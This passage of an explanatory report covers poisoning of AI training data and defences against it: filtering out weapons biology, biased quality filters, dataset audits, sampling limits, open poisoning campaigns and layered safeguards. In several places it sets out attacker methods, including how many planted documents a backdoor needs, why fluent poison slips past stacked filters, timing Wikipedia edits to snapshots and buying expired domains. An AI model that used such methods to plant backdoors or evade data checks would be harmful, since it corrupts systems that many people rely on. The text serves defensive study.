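| 500 | 50% | 250 | 1 million |

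Planting 25,000 documents takes a lot of work. If this filter ran after the ones that Graf and colleagues tested, an attacker would have to post more than 600,000 comments for 25,000 to reach it. A campaign of that size is also easier to notice, especially if every comment contains the same unusual phrase. Disguising the documents takes much less work, because an attacker who can lower the filter's recall to 50 per cent needs only 500 of them.

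### Filtering out a subject

Filters have a better record when the builder wants to keep a subject out of a model's knowledge. Most of the unwanted documents are then honest, such as research papers on dangerous viruses, and their authors are not trying to get past a filter. The definition of bad content is also easier to apply because it depends on what a text is about, not why somebody wrote it.

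*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, with and without biology text that could help somebody make a weapon. The filter used a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms that a language model had extracted from 15,231 relevant papers. Its simplest version dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms. This removed 8.42 per cent of the web documents used for most of the training and 9.36 per cent of a smaller, more scientific collection used at the end. In a milder version, a classifier checked the flagged documents in the smaller collection and restored some, which lowered the share removed there to 4.96 per cent.

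The researchers tested the models on questions about this kind of biology, each with four possible answers, so guessing would score about 25 per cent. In one test, the prompt included all four answers and the model picked one. In the other, the prompt included only the question, and the researchers checked which of the four answers the model assigned the highest probability.

| Filter | Answers shown | Answers not shown | Average on general tests |
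|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Blocklist only | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Blocklist, with a classifier in the final stage | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The filtered models did about as well as guessing when the answers were hidden, but scored well above 25 per cent when the answers were shown. This may reflect some remaining knowledge or skill at multiple-choice tests, although O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that other models could answer without reading them. The filtered models' general ability hardly changed.

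The blocklist had a recall of 98 per cent on labelled test documents, but only 44 per cent of the documents it flagged were on target. Many of the harmless test documents were also about biology, which lowered that second figure. However, more than a third of the test documents were on target, far more than on the web, which raised it. A stricter setting of the classifier would have removed 0.94 per cent of the web documents, against 8.42 per cent for the blocklist. If that setting is about right, roughly eight or nine of every ten documents the blocklist removed were harmless. O'Brien and colleagues accepted this deliberately because they preferred discarding too much to missing something.

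The loss of knowledge was fairly durable. The filtered models resisted relearning the unwanted material through up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of it, more than ten times as much as earlier methods applied after training could withstand. But when a prompt included a passage with the answer, the filtered models could use it as well as the unfiltered one. Removing a subject from the data therefore does little to stop a model that can search the web from using information about it.

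*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar experiment at Anthropic that targeted information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Filtering reduced the model's accuracy on questions about such weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent, where guessing again gives 25. The paper calls this a 33 per cent reduction because the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing. Tests of harmless abilities showed no significant loss. The paper does not report what share of the data the filter removed.

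Chen and colleagues found that the classifier with the best test score did not improve their filter. They had no labelled documents, so they had a language model write harmful and harmless examples. The classifier that did best on these examples was a large model with written instructions on what to flag. It was too expensive to run on the whole dataset, so they tried it as a second check on documents that a smaller classifier had flagged. Models trained on the resulting data showed slightly more knowledge of weapons than models trained without any filter. The smaller classifier worked better alone. Chen and colleagues suspect that real web documents differ too much from the artificial ones.

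A filter can also remove only part of a document. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried to keep medicine, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, out of a model while keeping biology in. Their classifier marks individual tokens as medical. Training then skips those tokens or replaces them with a blank, and keeps the rest of the document. In tests that removed between 3 and 50 per cent of all tokens, the model lost less knowledge of biology this way than when whole documents were dropped, for the same loss of medical knowledge.

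The effect grew with model size. With one 7,000th of the computing power, an unfiltered model could have predicted medical text as well as the 1.8-billion-parameter model trained with blanked-out tokens. When whole documents were dropped instead, the figure was about one 30th. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored about as well as guessing. Knowledge of biology fell slightly, but performance in other subjects did not.

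The filtering worked even though the classifier disagreed with the reference labels on 11 per cent of tokens. But when Rathi and Radford flipped some of the labels at random, even a small increase in errors made the filter much less effective. A builder with a poor classifier can compensate by removing more text, but the model then learns everything else somewhat less well. Rathi and Radford warn that much larger models might reverse the trend by learning a subject from the few passages the filter misses.

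It is less clear how long the ignorance lasts. *DETER* (2026) also filtered out medicine, in models of up to about a billion parameters. The largest filtered model caught up with an unfiltered one after training on only 100,000 tokens of medical articles, whereas the models of O'Brien and colleagues withstood 300 million. Part of the gap may come from the different tests. *DETER* measured how well a model predicts medical text, which probably improves as soon as the model picks up the vocabulary, while O'Brien and colleagues asked questions that require particular facts. When *DETER* added a training signal that pushes the model away from medical knowledge, catching up took about two million tokens.

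Not every subject filter has worked. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weights model, gpt-oss. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites a finding that one implementation of filtering was ineffective for gpt-oss. It adds that developers often do not publish how much data they filtered, which makes comparisons difficult.

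Filtering also seems to work better on knowledge than on behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues examined models that other researchers had trained on data without toxic text, and found them no more reliably resistant to harmful fine-tuning than unfiltered ones. They suspect that a specific scientific fact comes from few documents, whereas a model can be rude or compliant without any special knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also finds filtering more effective for broad domains of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. Poisoning usually aims at a narrow behaviour, so a filter's success at removing virology knowledge is only weak evidence that it could remove a backdoor.

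Even harmful knowledge can be hard to separate from harmless knowledge. Anthropic cautions that some abilities with both kinds of use may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to isolate them.

### What a quality score measures

Quality classifiers often remove more text than any other filter. *Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) follows earlier work in keeping the top-scoring 10 per cent of the data in each language. This cut-off is relative, so it keeps 100 million documents out of a billion whether the billion are mostly good or mostly bad.

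Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-3, its 2020 large language model. The examples of good text came from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages that had been popular on Reddit, and the comparison group was a random sample of Common Crawl. The classifier learned which words and short phrases were more common in one group than in the other, and it told the two groups apart with 91.7 per cent accuracy.

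Nobody had rated these texts for quality, and the labels recorded only where each text came from. Some builders instead train a language model on the good examples and score each document by how well that model predicts it, according to *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (2024). The survey notes that no set of examples is likely to include every kind of text that people value.

Gururangan and colleagues tested whose writing scores badly by running the classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools. Articles scored higher if they came from larger schools, from cities, or from areas with more expensive homes and more university graduates. Opinion pieces about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 percentage points higher than those about food, with length and style held constant. Writing in the first or second person lowered the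 score by 5 points, and doubling the length raised it by 9.

A builder who uses such a filter will therefore lose more honest writing from some people than from others. A single false positive rate for the whole dataset doesn't show this difference. The filter may wrongly reject few news reports but many personal essays by rural teenagers.

Gururangan and colleagues also found that the classifier's scores did not line up with three other measures of quality: ratings of how factual news sources are, marks for exam essays, and literary prizes. Word counts are a poor guide to truth because "the bridge is safe" and "the bridge is not safe" share almost all their words, and at most one of them is true. A classifier that counts words and phrases has no information about the bridge or the writer's motives.

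Better classifiers have not solved this problem. *QuRating* (2024) had a language model compare texts for qualities such as writing style and educational value. The model rated English text more favourably, despite instructions to ignore the language. *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold* (2025) found that quality classifiers improve models by removing the worst text, and that the text they keep does not particularly resemble the good examples used to train them. It also found that irrelevant features such as length affect the classifiers' scores.

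Builders may come to use these filters less. Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, trained models on a 670-million-token sample of Common Crawl and on five filtered versions of it. The strictest version, which followed the recipe of the DCLM-Baseline dataset, kept 2.1 per cent of the text. Small models did better with filtering, but models with at least 330 million parameters predicted cleaner text best after enough passes over the unfiltered sample. Large enough models also tolerated added documents of random letters, and they benefited from added real documents whose words had been shuffled.

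Mohri and colleagues estimate that, for all of Common Crawl up to 2023, unfiltered text might become the better choice at about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used to train each of their models. The estimate extrapolates from much smaller runs and concerns average quality, not attacks. Mohri and colleagues acknowledge that somebody could construct harmful data, such as false text that looks exactly like good text, but say they did not find much of it in Common Crawl.

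If builders loosen their filters to gain more text, they will lose some protection they may not know they have. The Dolma 3 filters were not designed to detect planted comments, yet they removed about 95 per cent of them. Without those filters, the attacker who had to post 6,300 comments to get 250 into the training set would need to post about 350.

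## Audits of released datasets and what sampling can show

When a builder publishes a filtered dataset, outsiders can audit it for bad content that the filters missed. An audit can prove that the dataset contains at least a certain amount of bad content. Certifying the dataset as clean requires proof that it contains none, and guaranteeing a model's behaviour may require proof that the dataset contains no more than a certain number of bad documents.

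### Two audits of filtered text

C4, short for Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, is a text dataset used to train early large language models such as T5. Its builders started from Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. They kept pages that a language detector rated at least 99 per cent likely to be English, and dropped pages that had fewer than five sentences or contained any word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examined the 365 million documents that remained.

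Google Patents contributed more text to C4 than any other website. More than a tenth of its patents in C4 came from offices that require applications in a language other than English, so software had probably translated many of them. Software had also extracted the text of some older patents from scanned pages, misspelling some words and skipping others. This text could pass C4's filters because none of them tested who or what had written a page.

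Dodge and colleagues also searched C4 for exact copies of benchmark material. In tests of text generation, between 1.9 and 24.9 per cent of the reference answers appeared in C4. In tests of language understanding, between 1.8 and 53.6 per cent of the input texts appeared there without their answers. These documents are harmless by themselves, but a model that has memorised an answer can score well without having the skill being tested.

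C4's blocklist makes it easy to certify that no document contains a listed word. It removed 30 million documents containing 42 billion tokens, about a fifth of the text that had passed the other filters. The removed documents averaged 1,400 tokens and the remaining ones 427, presumably because a longer document is more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues found that the blocklist disproportionately removed text by and about minorities, such as pages in African American English or about gay and transgender people.

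Kreutzer, Caswell and colleagues (2021), in *Quality at a Glance*, had 51 volunteers check samples from five public multilingual datasets. The samples came from 205 collections, each in one language or one pair of languages. The volunteers took about 100 random lines from each collection, and one person judged each line. A line counted as correct if it was in the right language and, in translation datasets, if both halves had the same meaning. The instructions allowed small mistakes.

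| Dataset | Contents | Sentences checked | Correct, all languages counted equally | Correct, languages weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CCAligned | Translations | 8,037 | 29% | 54% |
| ParaCrawl | Translations | 2,214 | 76% | 83% |
| WikiMatrix | Translations | 1,997 | 24% | 51% |
| OSCAR | Single languages | 3,517 | 87% | 99% |
| mC4 | Single languages | 5,314 | 72% | 93% |

The last two columns differ because the languages with the most text are much cleaner. Eight of them make up over 63 per cent of mC4, the multilingual version of C4, so someone who checked random lines from the whole dataset would mostly see good text. In 15 of the 205 collections, the volunteers found no correct lines, and in 87 fewer than half of the lines were correct. Much of the text labelled Hawaiian in mC4 was in Twi, a language of Ghana. For 11 languages in CCAligned, more than 10 per cent of the sample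 was pornographic.

The volunteers read about 21,000 sentences out of roughly 18 billion. Kreutzer and colleagues deliberately favoured languages with little text, so the percentages are rough and do not describe the datasets as a whole.

A filter that checks one sentence at a time would miss some of the errors. In one pair, the English sentence names Boris Johnson as prime minister of the UK, and the Dutch sentence names Mark Rutte as prime minister of the Netherlands. Both were true at the time, but they are not translations of each other.

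Kreutzer and colleagues also tried to clean the worst CCAligned collections with a better language detector. The median share of correct sentences rose from 14 to 44 per cent, but the detector removed 77.5 per cent of the correct sentences.

Both audits date from 2021, before chatbots became popular, so an audit of a new crawl would probably find much more machine-written text.

### Personal data in an image dataset

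CommonPool is an image dataset published in 2023 as a table of 12.8 billion web links with captions. In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) searched a random 0.1 per cent of it, or 12.8 million entries, for information that identifies people.

To find résumés, the researchers ran software that reads the text in images and searched the results for words such as "curriculum vitae". This produced 3,634 downloadable images. They looked at each one and kept 805 that were legible and not obviously fake. For 168 of these, they found a person online who matched the document in at least three details, such as job title, city and university. Scaling this up to the whole dataset gives an estimate of between 136,000 and 200,000 résumés of real people, with 95 per cent confidence. The true number is probably higher, because the search missed some résumés and many real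 people have no public profile.

To protect privacy, CommonPool's builders ran a face detector over the images, and the standard download program blurs every face the detector marked. In the builders' test, the detector found 90.5 per cent of faces. Hong and colleagues estimate that it missed faces in at least 100 million images. In one group of 139 pictures that showed a face and came with someone's full name, 20 had no marked face.

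The dataset has also changed since its release. By April 2025, 21.4 per cent of the links in the sample no longer worked. A link that still works can lead to a different image, for example after someone buys an expired domain, so an audit of links describes only the images they led to on the day of the download.

### Illegal images and lists of known material

In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) searched LAION-5B, another image dataset, for images of child sexual abuse. The dataset contained about 5.8 billion links, and developers had trained Stable Diffusion, a popular image generator, on parts of it.

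Thiel's main tool was PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service that compares an image's hash, or fingerprint, with those of known abuse images. In the interview *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel recalled that the service allowed about five checks a second. At that speed, checking the whole dataset would take 37 years. A random sample would not have helped much either. The investigation confirmed 1,008 working links, or about one in 5.8 million, so a 95 per cent chance of finding even one would require about 17 million random checks, or 40 days.

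He therefore looked where such images were most likely to be. LAION, the non-profit that built the dataset, had already scored every image for how likely it was to be unsafe, and Thiel began with the highest-scoring images. He then searched for images similar to the confirmed ones and ran a classifier to find abuse images that were not yet on any list. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which is legally allowed to view such material, verified the results.

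This kind of search finds far more than random sampling does, but it can't put an upper limit on what remains. About 30 per cent of the links Thiel checked were already dead, and the images behind them may have been online when developers trained earlier models. Thiel's "gut feeling" was that the true number could be two to five times what he had found.

LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned version, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. To make it, LAION (2024) compared the dataset with about 16.2 million fingerprints of known or suspected material from the Canadian Centre and the Internet Watch Foundation, another child-protection organisation, plus 3,114 from Thiel. It removed 2,236 matching links, including the 1,008 that Thiel's investigation had confirmed, without anyone at LAION needing to open an image.

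The comparison certifies that no image in Re-LAION-5B had a fingerprint on those lists as of July 2024. But it does not cover images that nobody had listed by then. It also misses altered copies of listed images, because LAION used exact fingerprints, which change completely if anyone resizes the picture or edits a single pixel.

According to LAION's figures, the fingerprints from the two child-protection organisations matched at most 1,147 of the 2,236 links, so at least 1,089, nearly half, matched only Thiel's. Without his search, LAION could have truthfully certified that nothing in the dataset matched 16.2 million fingerprints and still left those links in. LAION did not inspect the links, so some may have been dead or harmless.

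LAION calls 2,236 a "strict upper bound", but only for material that its partners knew about. It also argues that the figure refutes estimates of many thousands of links, but a list of known images cannot be used to count unknown ones. LAION concludes that current filters "alone are not reliable enough" to keep such images out. 404 Media's *Massive AI Dataset Back Online After Being Cleaned of Child Sexual Abuse* quotes an earlier, more cautious remark from LAION that "there's no guarantee all of them are out."

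LAION also removed about 65 million links, 1.1 per cent of the dataset, that had both a very high unsafe score and suspicious keywords. This probably caught some illegal images that were not on any list, but it removed roughly 29,000 other links for every match with a list. Removing the extra links also solved a problem that had worried Thiel. If LAION had removed only the matches, anyone could have compared the old and new versions of the dataset to get a directory of illegal images.

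### How much a clean sample proves

A builder can put an upper limit on the share of bad documents by inspecting a random sample. If a share b of the documents is bad, the chance that n random documents are all clean is (1 − b)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−bn) when b is small. This chance drops below 5 per cent once bn exceeds about 3. So if all n documents are clean, the builder can say with 95 per cent confidence that the bad share is below about 3/n.

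The table applies this rule to a dataset of one billion documents.

| Random documents inspected, all apparently clean | Limit on bad documents if inspectors miss nothing | Limit if inspectors miss half |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 million | 60 million |
| 10,000 | 300,000 | 600,000 |
| 1 million | 3,000 | 6,000 |
| 12 million | 250 | 500 |

A sample of 100 lines was enough for Kreutzer and colleagues because the faults they were looking for were common. By the same rule, if 100 random lines from a collection are all wrong, probably fewer than about 3 per cent of its lines are correct.

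Rare poison is much harder to rule out. If a sample of ten thousand documents is clean, the dataset could still contain up to 300,000 bad ones, 1,200 times as many as the 250 that can be enough for a simple backdoor. Lowering that limit to 250 would require inspecting 12 million documents, which would take a hundred people a year of full-time work at one minute per document. A dataset of ten billion documents would require 120 million inspections, because 250 documents would make up a tenth as large a share of it.

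Even this would not certify the dataset as clean. If only one of the billion documents is bad, a random sample must contain 950 million documents to have a 95 per cent chance of including it.

If inspectors recognise only a fraction r of the bad documents they read, the limit rises from 3/n to 3/(rn). If they recognise half, the builder needs 24 million inspections instead of 12 million to get the limit below 250 bad documents. Mistakes are common even when the faults are obvious. On CCAligned, volunteers who did not know a language agreed with proficient speakers about whether a line was correct only 79 per cent of the time. Poison can be much harder to spot, as it was for the human checkers in Zeng and colleagues' tests. If inspectors cannot recognise the poison at all, finding none in a sample of any size is no evidence that the dataset is free of it.

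A builder can estimate r by mixing known bad documents into the sample, but the estimate applies only to poison that resembles those documents. The same limit applies when software inspects the documents, although software could inspect 12 million of them quickly.

If inspectors wrongly flag one good document in 1,000, a sample of 12 million produces about 12,000 false alarms, and someone has to review every flagged document before the builder can call the sample clean. If one flagged document turns out to be bad, the limit rises from 250 to about 400, assuming the inspectors missed nothing.

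Sampling works better when the builder knows where to look. In the earlier example of the obscure accounting program, with 100 honest pages and 250 poisoned ones, one person could read all 350 pages in a day. But the builder would first have to suspect that program out of all the subjects on the web, and then recognise which pages were poisoned.

### Attempts to poison models in the open

Some people openly say they are trying to poison AI models. The organisers of Poison Fountain, a project that began in January 2026, state on its website that they want to "inflict damage on machine intelligence systems", according to *Engineers Deploy “Poison Fountain” That Scrambles Brains of AI Systems* (Landymore, 2026). They ask website owners to hide links that lead crawlers to a "practically endless stream" of poisoned data. A member told *The Register*, a technology news site, that the data consist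 of code with logic errors and other bugs, and that people at major US AI companies are involved. These are the organisers' own claims, and Landymore reports no measured effect on any model.

The finding that 250 documents can be enough probably doesn't apply here, because ordinary buggy code has no rare trigger and competes with all the working code in the dataset. The organisers want to do general damage, which in the experiments of Halder and colleagues depended on the share of the training data that was corrupted. A builder can also easily exclude an endless stream of text from one known source, but may miss copies on other sites.

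*Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines how data filters treat the output of Poison Fountain and similar tools. Most of Poison Fountain's text imitates technical documentation, so the paper compares it with 2,000 pieces of genuine documentation from seven open-source projects. Without this comparison, a filter that rejects all technical writing might appear to have detected the poison. The paper also runs the filters on three published attacks to see whether they can tell clean data from poison that is known to work. Tests like these can show whether poison would get into a dataset, but not whether it would change a model.

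By the summer of 2026, the idea had a larger following. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes the goal as feeding bad information to future AI systems until they become less useful. According to AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026), a Reddit forum on data poisoning had gained 46,000 followers since January. The forum's best-known success was a set of posts claiming that Donald Trump had died of rabies on 7 June 2026. For a while, DuckDuckGo's AI search summary repeated this to people who asked whether he was dead.

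The summary was a visible effect, but it is not evidence that the pretraining data was poisoned. AI search tools usually read current web pages when someone asks a question, so a false post can change their answers without being in any training data. This explanation is more likely here because the false answer concerned a recent date and later disappeared.

AdNews also quotes Robbie Ford, a media researcher at Monash University, who called such attacks "pretty effective" but gave no measurements. He added that companies do much the same when they try to get AI systems to mention their brands, and that whether to call it poisoning depends on one's perspective. Reddit said it had caught around 25,000 fake posts and comments with its recent improvements. It said it had taken no action against the forum because the forum's content was clearly satire, though a crawler that saves the posts does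 not record whether the writers were joking.

None of these reports documents a deployed model whose behaviour changed because of poisoned pretraining data. Confirming such a case would be difficult because an investigator would have to find the poison in the training data and show that it caused the change, ideally by training a similar model without it. Outsiders could audit C4, CommonPool and LAION-5B only because their builders had published them. Thiel suspects that other image generators have the same problem as those trained on LAION-5B, but outsiders cannot check datasets that companies keep secret.

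A lack of confirmed cases would also be weak evidence that attacks are rare, because undetected attacks are not reported. By the sampling rule, if each successful attack had a 1 per cent chance of discovery, there would still be a 5 per cent chance that none of 300 such attacks had been discovered. The real chance of discovery is unknown, and it is probably lowest for backdoors.

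## What defenders do in practice and what rules ask of them

Poisoned text has to enter the dataset through some page at some time, even if nobody detects it. Defenders can block a few of these routes by tracking each document's provenance, without having to recognise the poisoned text.

### Pages that change after the check

*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) describes two weaknesses in how builders assemble and share web datasets. The first affects datasets that consist of links, as many image datasets do. Each user must download the images again, and by then an attacker may have bought an expired domain and replaced the images there.

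In 2023, controlling 0.01 per cent of the dataset LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures, would have cost less than $60 a year. Another dataset, COYO-700M, was already vulnerable on the day it was released. Its builders had spent nearly a year collecting links, and by then anyone with $1,000 could have bought the web addresses behind 0.1 per cent of its pictures.

Carlini and colleagues bought six lapsed addresses for each of ten datasets to find out whether people still download them. They served no pictures and logged the requests. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 pictures in their own copy of LAION-400M, 0.00025 per cent of the total, and trained an image model on it. The attack made the model misclassify a chosen picture 60 per cent of the time. They searched two of the datasets for signs that somebody had already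 poisoned them this way and found none.

The remedy is a cryptographic hash, an exact fingerprint of the file. The maintainer publishes the hash of every picture as first collected, and the download program discards any picture that no longer matches. This stops the attack but can also discard much of the dataset. Of the 3.3 million pictures in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those had their original hash. A hash check would have discarded 62 per cent of the surviving pictures, probably in most cases because a website had resized or re-encoded them. A perceptual hash tolerates such small changes, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

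### Edits timed for a snapshot

The second weakness affects Wikipedia. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but builders train on snapshots that Wikipedia publishes twice a month. Vandalism on a page when a snapshot is taken stays in that snapshot permanently, even if a volunteer repairs the live page minutes later. The snapshots follow a predictable schedule, so an attacker can time an edit to be included.

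Carlini and colleagues used public records of past edits and repairs to estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5 per cent of the articles in an English Wikipedia snapshot. They did not edit any articles themselves. For other languages, the median was 8.2 per cent and the highest was 25.3 per cent. The researchers do not expect anyone to reach these totals, because Wikipedia limits rapid editing and bans abusive users, but a simple backdoor may need only 250 documents.

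They propose two remedies, which both force an attacker to keep the vandalism in place for longer:

- Wikipedia could save articles in random order. Volunteers take 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the process were spread over 24 hours, a single badly timed edit would miss the snapshot about 90 per cent of the time.
- Wikipedia could hold each snapshot back and apply corrections from trusted moderators before releasing it. Waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of vandalism caught from 50 to 90 per cent.

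Neither remedy works well for articles that few people watch, or for edits that look correct to a human reader.

Adoption has been patchy. Carlini and colleagues reported that six datasets had added hashes after their warning, but three of these were parts of LAION-5B, which LAION later withdrew. Carlini and colleagues also added optional hash checking to the most popular download program. Three datasets that came out after the paper's first version had no hashes at all. Researchers at Wikimedia, the organisation behind Wikipedia, acknowledged the snapshot problem, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the process. Two years later, *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies in four countries, still described the snapshots as taken at known times and recommended both remedies.

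### What a hash can and cannot guarantee

A matching hash guarantees that data are unchanged since someone computed the hash, but not that they were good at that time. A vandalised Wikipedia snapshot has a valid hash, and so does a web page on which an attacker left a comment before the crawler arrived. Digital signatures add information about who approved a version, and the NSA recommends them for original data and every later revision, but a signer can approve poison by mistake. The NSA also recommends content credentials, which are signed records of a file's origin and edits, though its guidance quotes a warning that these alone do not show whether the content is "true".

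Hashes help less with text than with pictures. Common Crawl stores copies of web pages, so a builder who downloads the archive does not have to fetch them again from websites that may have new owners. The harder problem is that a web crawl never had a trusted version to compare with, or a moderator to repair bad pages. Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an item only if it appears on many different websites, and the NSA repeats the suggestion. An attacker would then have to control many sites instead of one. However, this rule would exclude honest information that only one site has published, and a falsehood that many sites repeat would still pass.

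### Eight layers for one dataset

Since no single measure is enough, a careful builder combines several. Suppose the dataset has one billion documents, and an attacker wants to plant a simple backdoor by adding 250 more. The builder could use the following measures.

| Layer | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source limits | Poison on sites the builder excludes | Much of the available text |
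| Caps per contributor | Floods of documents from one account or site | Text from prolific honest writers |
| Deduplication | Copies and near-copies of the same poison | Honest text that many sites repeat |
| Several filters | Poison that looks odd or resembles known attacks | More good documents with every filter |
| Human review of a sample | Common faults, including broken filters | A month of one person's work per 10,000 documents |
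| Tests of the trained model | Bad behaviour that testers think to look for | Staff time and computing power |
| Limits on the deployed system | Certain harmful actions, whatever their cause | Slower and less useful agents |
| Records that allow retraining | Further use of poison after its discovery | Storage, and a new training run if needed |

Strict source limits discard more data than the other early layers. According to El-Mhamdi and colleagues, web pages made up 27 per cent of the training data for Google's PaLM and social media conversations another 50 per cent, while Wikipedia supplied 4 per cent. A builder who accepted only reputable publishers would lose most of that data. Milder limits remove less. For example, deleting comment sections would close the route that Graf and colleagues measured, and they found comments on only 3.4 per cent of pages. But the Wikipedia attack shows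 that even a reputable site can contain poisoned text.

A cap on documents per contributor is hard to enforce because a web crawl records the site a page came from, but usually not the person who wrote each part of it. An attacker who leaves one comment on each of 250 sites never reaches a cap per site. If the builder could cap each account at ten documents, the attacker would need 25 accounts to place 250, and fake accounts are cheap. The support for caps is mostly theoretical. In the theorem about averages, the damage depends on the share of contributors who are poisoners, so a cap helps only if one attacker cannot pose as many contributors.

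Deduplication catches attackers who paste the same text in many places. A language model can reword a comment 250 times for very little money, so deduplication mainly stops careless attackers. It can also conflict with the rule of trusting only claims that appear on many sites, because it deletes the repeated copies. A builder who wants to use both has to count the sites before removing the duplicates.

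The best evidence on filters is mixed. The three filters that Graf and colleagues tested let through 5.5 per cent of planted comments, but nobody had designed those comments from the start to pass. Human review adds little against rare poison, since a clean sample of 10,000 documents is compatible with 300,000 bad ones in the dataset. It is still worth the money because it can reveal other kinds of fault. Reading 100 lines was enough to show that much of the "Hawaiian" in one dataset was in another language, which could otherwise have spoiled the whole collection.

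Tests of the trained model can find a bias that shows up in ordinary use, such as a preference for one brand. They are much less effective at finding a backdoor that only a specific trigger activates, and ordinary tests did not reveal the one in Hu and colleagues' agents. Defenders can sometimes repair a model without finding the trigger, as Lukas and Kerschbaum did with image classifiers, but those classifiers were far smaller than today's language models.

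Limits on the deployed system do not depend on the training data. If the computer on which an agent runs blocks connections to every server outside an approved list, the backdoor described by Hu and colleagues cannot fetch the attacker's program, however much poison got into the dataset. The attacker would have to place the program on an approved server or find another harmful command. Of the eight layers, this one probably gives a company that uses agents the most protection for its money, but it does not stop a chatbot from recommending a bad product or repeating a false claim.

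Record-keeping is the last layer of defence, for use when the others have failed. The NSA recommends a signed database to which staff can only add entries, so that nobody can secretly rewrite the history of the data. When someone crops or edits an item, the new version becomes a separate entry with a note of the change. If the database fails its signature check before a training run, the builder should abort the run and look for the alteration. A builder who later learns that a site was hostile can use the records to find every document from it, identify the models trained on those documents and retrain without them. The records cannot show which documents caused a bad behaviour, and that question had no single answer in the experiments of Clarke and colleagues.

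### When miss rates can be multiplied

Multiplying the miss rates of several filters gives their combined miss rate only if the filters fail independently, meaning that a poisoned document that gets past one filter is no more likely than any other to get past the next. If three independent filters each miss 10 per cent of poisoned documents, together they miss 0.1 per cent, or 25 of 25,000 planted documents. If the filters are not independent, the second rate in the product has to be the miss rate among documents that the first filter missed, and the third has to be the rate among documents that both missed.

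Those rates can be far higher than 10 per cent. Suppose nine tenths of the poison is crude and one tenth is fluent. Each filter misses 2 per cent of the crude documents and 82 per cent of the fluent ones. Within each group, the filters fail independently.

| Poison | Missed by one filter | Missed by all three |
|---|---|---|
| Crude (90% of documents) | 2% | 0.0008% |
| Fluent (10% of documents) | 82% | 55% |
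| All | 10% | 5.5% |

Each filter still has a recall of 90 per cent overall, but about 1,400 of the 25,000 documents get through instead of 25. The first filter removes nearly all the crude poison, so the second and third mostly receive documents that they are also bad at catching. An attacker who understood this would write only fluent documents, and nearly 14,000 would get through.

In the worst case, all three filters miss exactly the same documents. The combined miss rate is then 10 per cent, and the second and third filters add only false alarms. Real filters probably fall between the extremes, since many learn from similar examples of good text.

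Layers of defense are more likely to be independent if they use different kinds of evidence. Fluent writing may help a document get past every text filter, but it does not help an agent reach a blocked server. Even then, one event can defeat several layers. For example, someone who takes over a trusted Wikipedia moderator's account could get past both the source limits and the delayed snapshot.

Instead of multiplying the filters' failure rates, a builder can plant harmless test documents and count how many get through the whole chain of filters, much as Graf and colleagues did with comments. The count reflects any overlap between the filters' failures, but only for the kinds of documents the builder thought to plant.

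### Certifying people instead of text

El-Mhamdi and colleagues propose that the field authenticate the people who supply data rather than improve its filters. Their "gold standard" is proof of personhood, which would give every person one unique digital identifier that others can verify. Several existing schemes approximate this with a web of trust, in which people vouch for others they know. El-Mhamdi and colleagues add that similar techniques could certify a contributor's expertise, and that training methods should then use this information.

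The proposal fits their theorem well, because an attacker who can open a million accounts can raise the share of poisoners at will. Proof of personhood would require the attacker to recruit people, or steal or rent their identifiers, and would also make the caps in the layered defence meaningful.

Certifying contributors as human would not stop a determined company. At ten documents per person, submitting 250 poisoned documents would take 25 people. If filters let through only 5.5 per cent of poisoned documents, it would take about 450 people, whom a large firm or a government could still recruit. Certified humans also write hate speech and falsehoods, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues themselves emphasise, and their theorem still applies to any poisoners who remain among the certified contributors.

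Their other remedy is to build large, secure public datasets of human judgments, above all on how influential AI systems should behave. They cite Tournesol, a non-profit project with which one of them is affiliated, as an example of collaborative work on which content should be recommended. Such judgments could define "good" for a quality classifier, in place of whatever examples its builder chose. But someone who can submit false judgments can poison this dataset too, so it also depends on knowing who the contributors are.

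El-Mhamdi and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia has about 4 billion words, while a billion people typing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ in a decade. They concede that restricting large models to high-quality datasets would greatly harm performance. The most obvious objection to paying people to judge everything is cost. At one minute per document and $15 an hour, judging each of a billion documents once would cost about $250 million, which the largest companies could afford. The more serious problem is that judges might not recognise poison, which can consist of ordinary sentences or lists of numbers.

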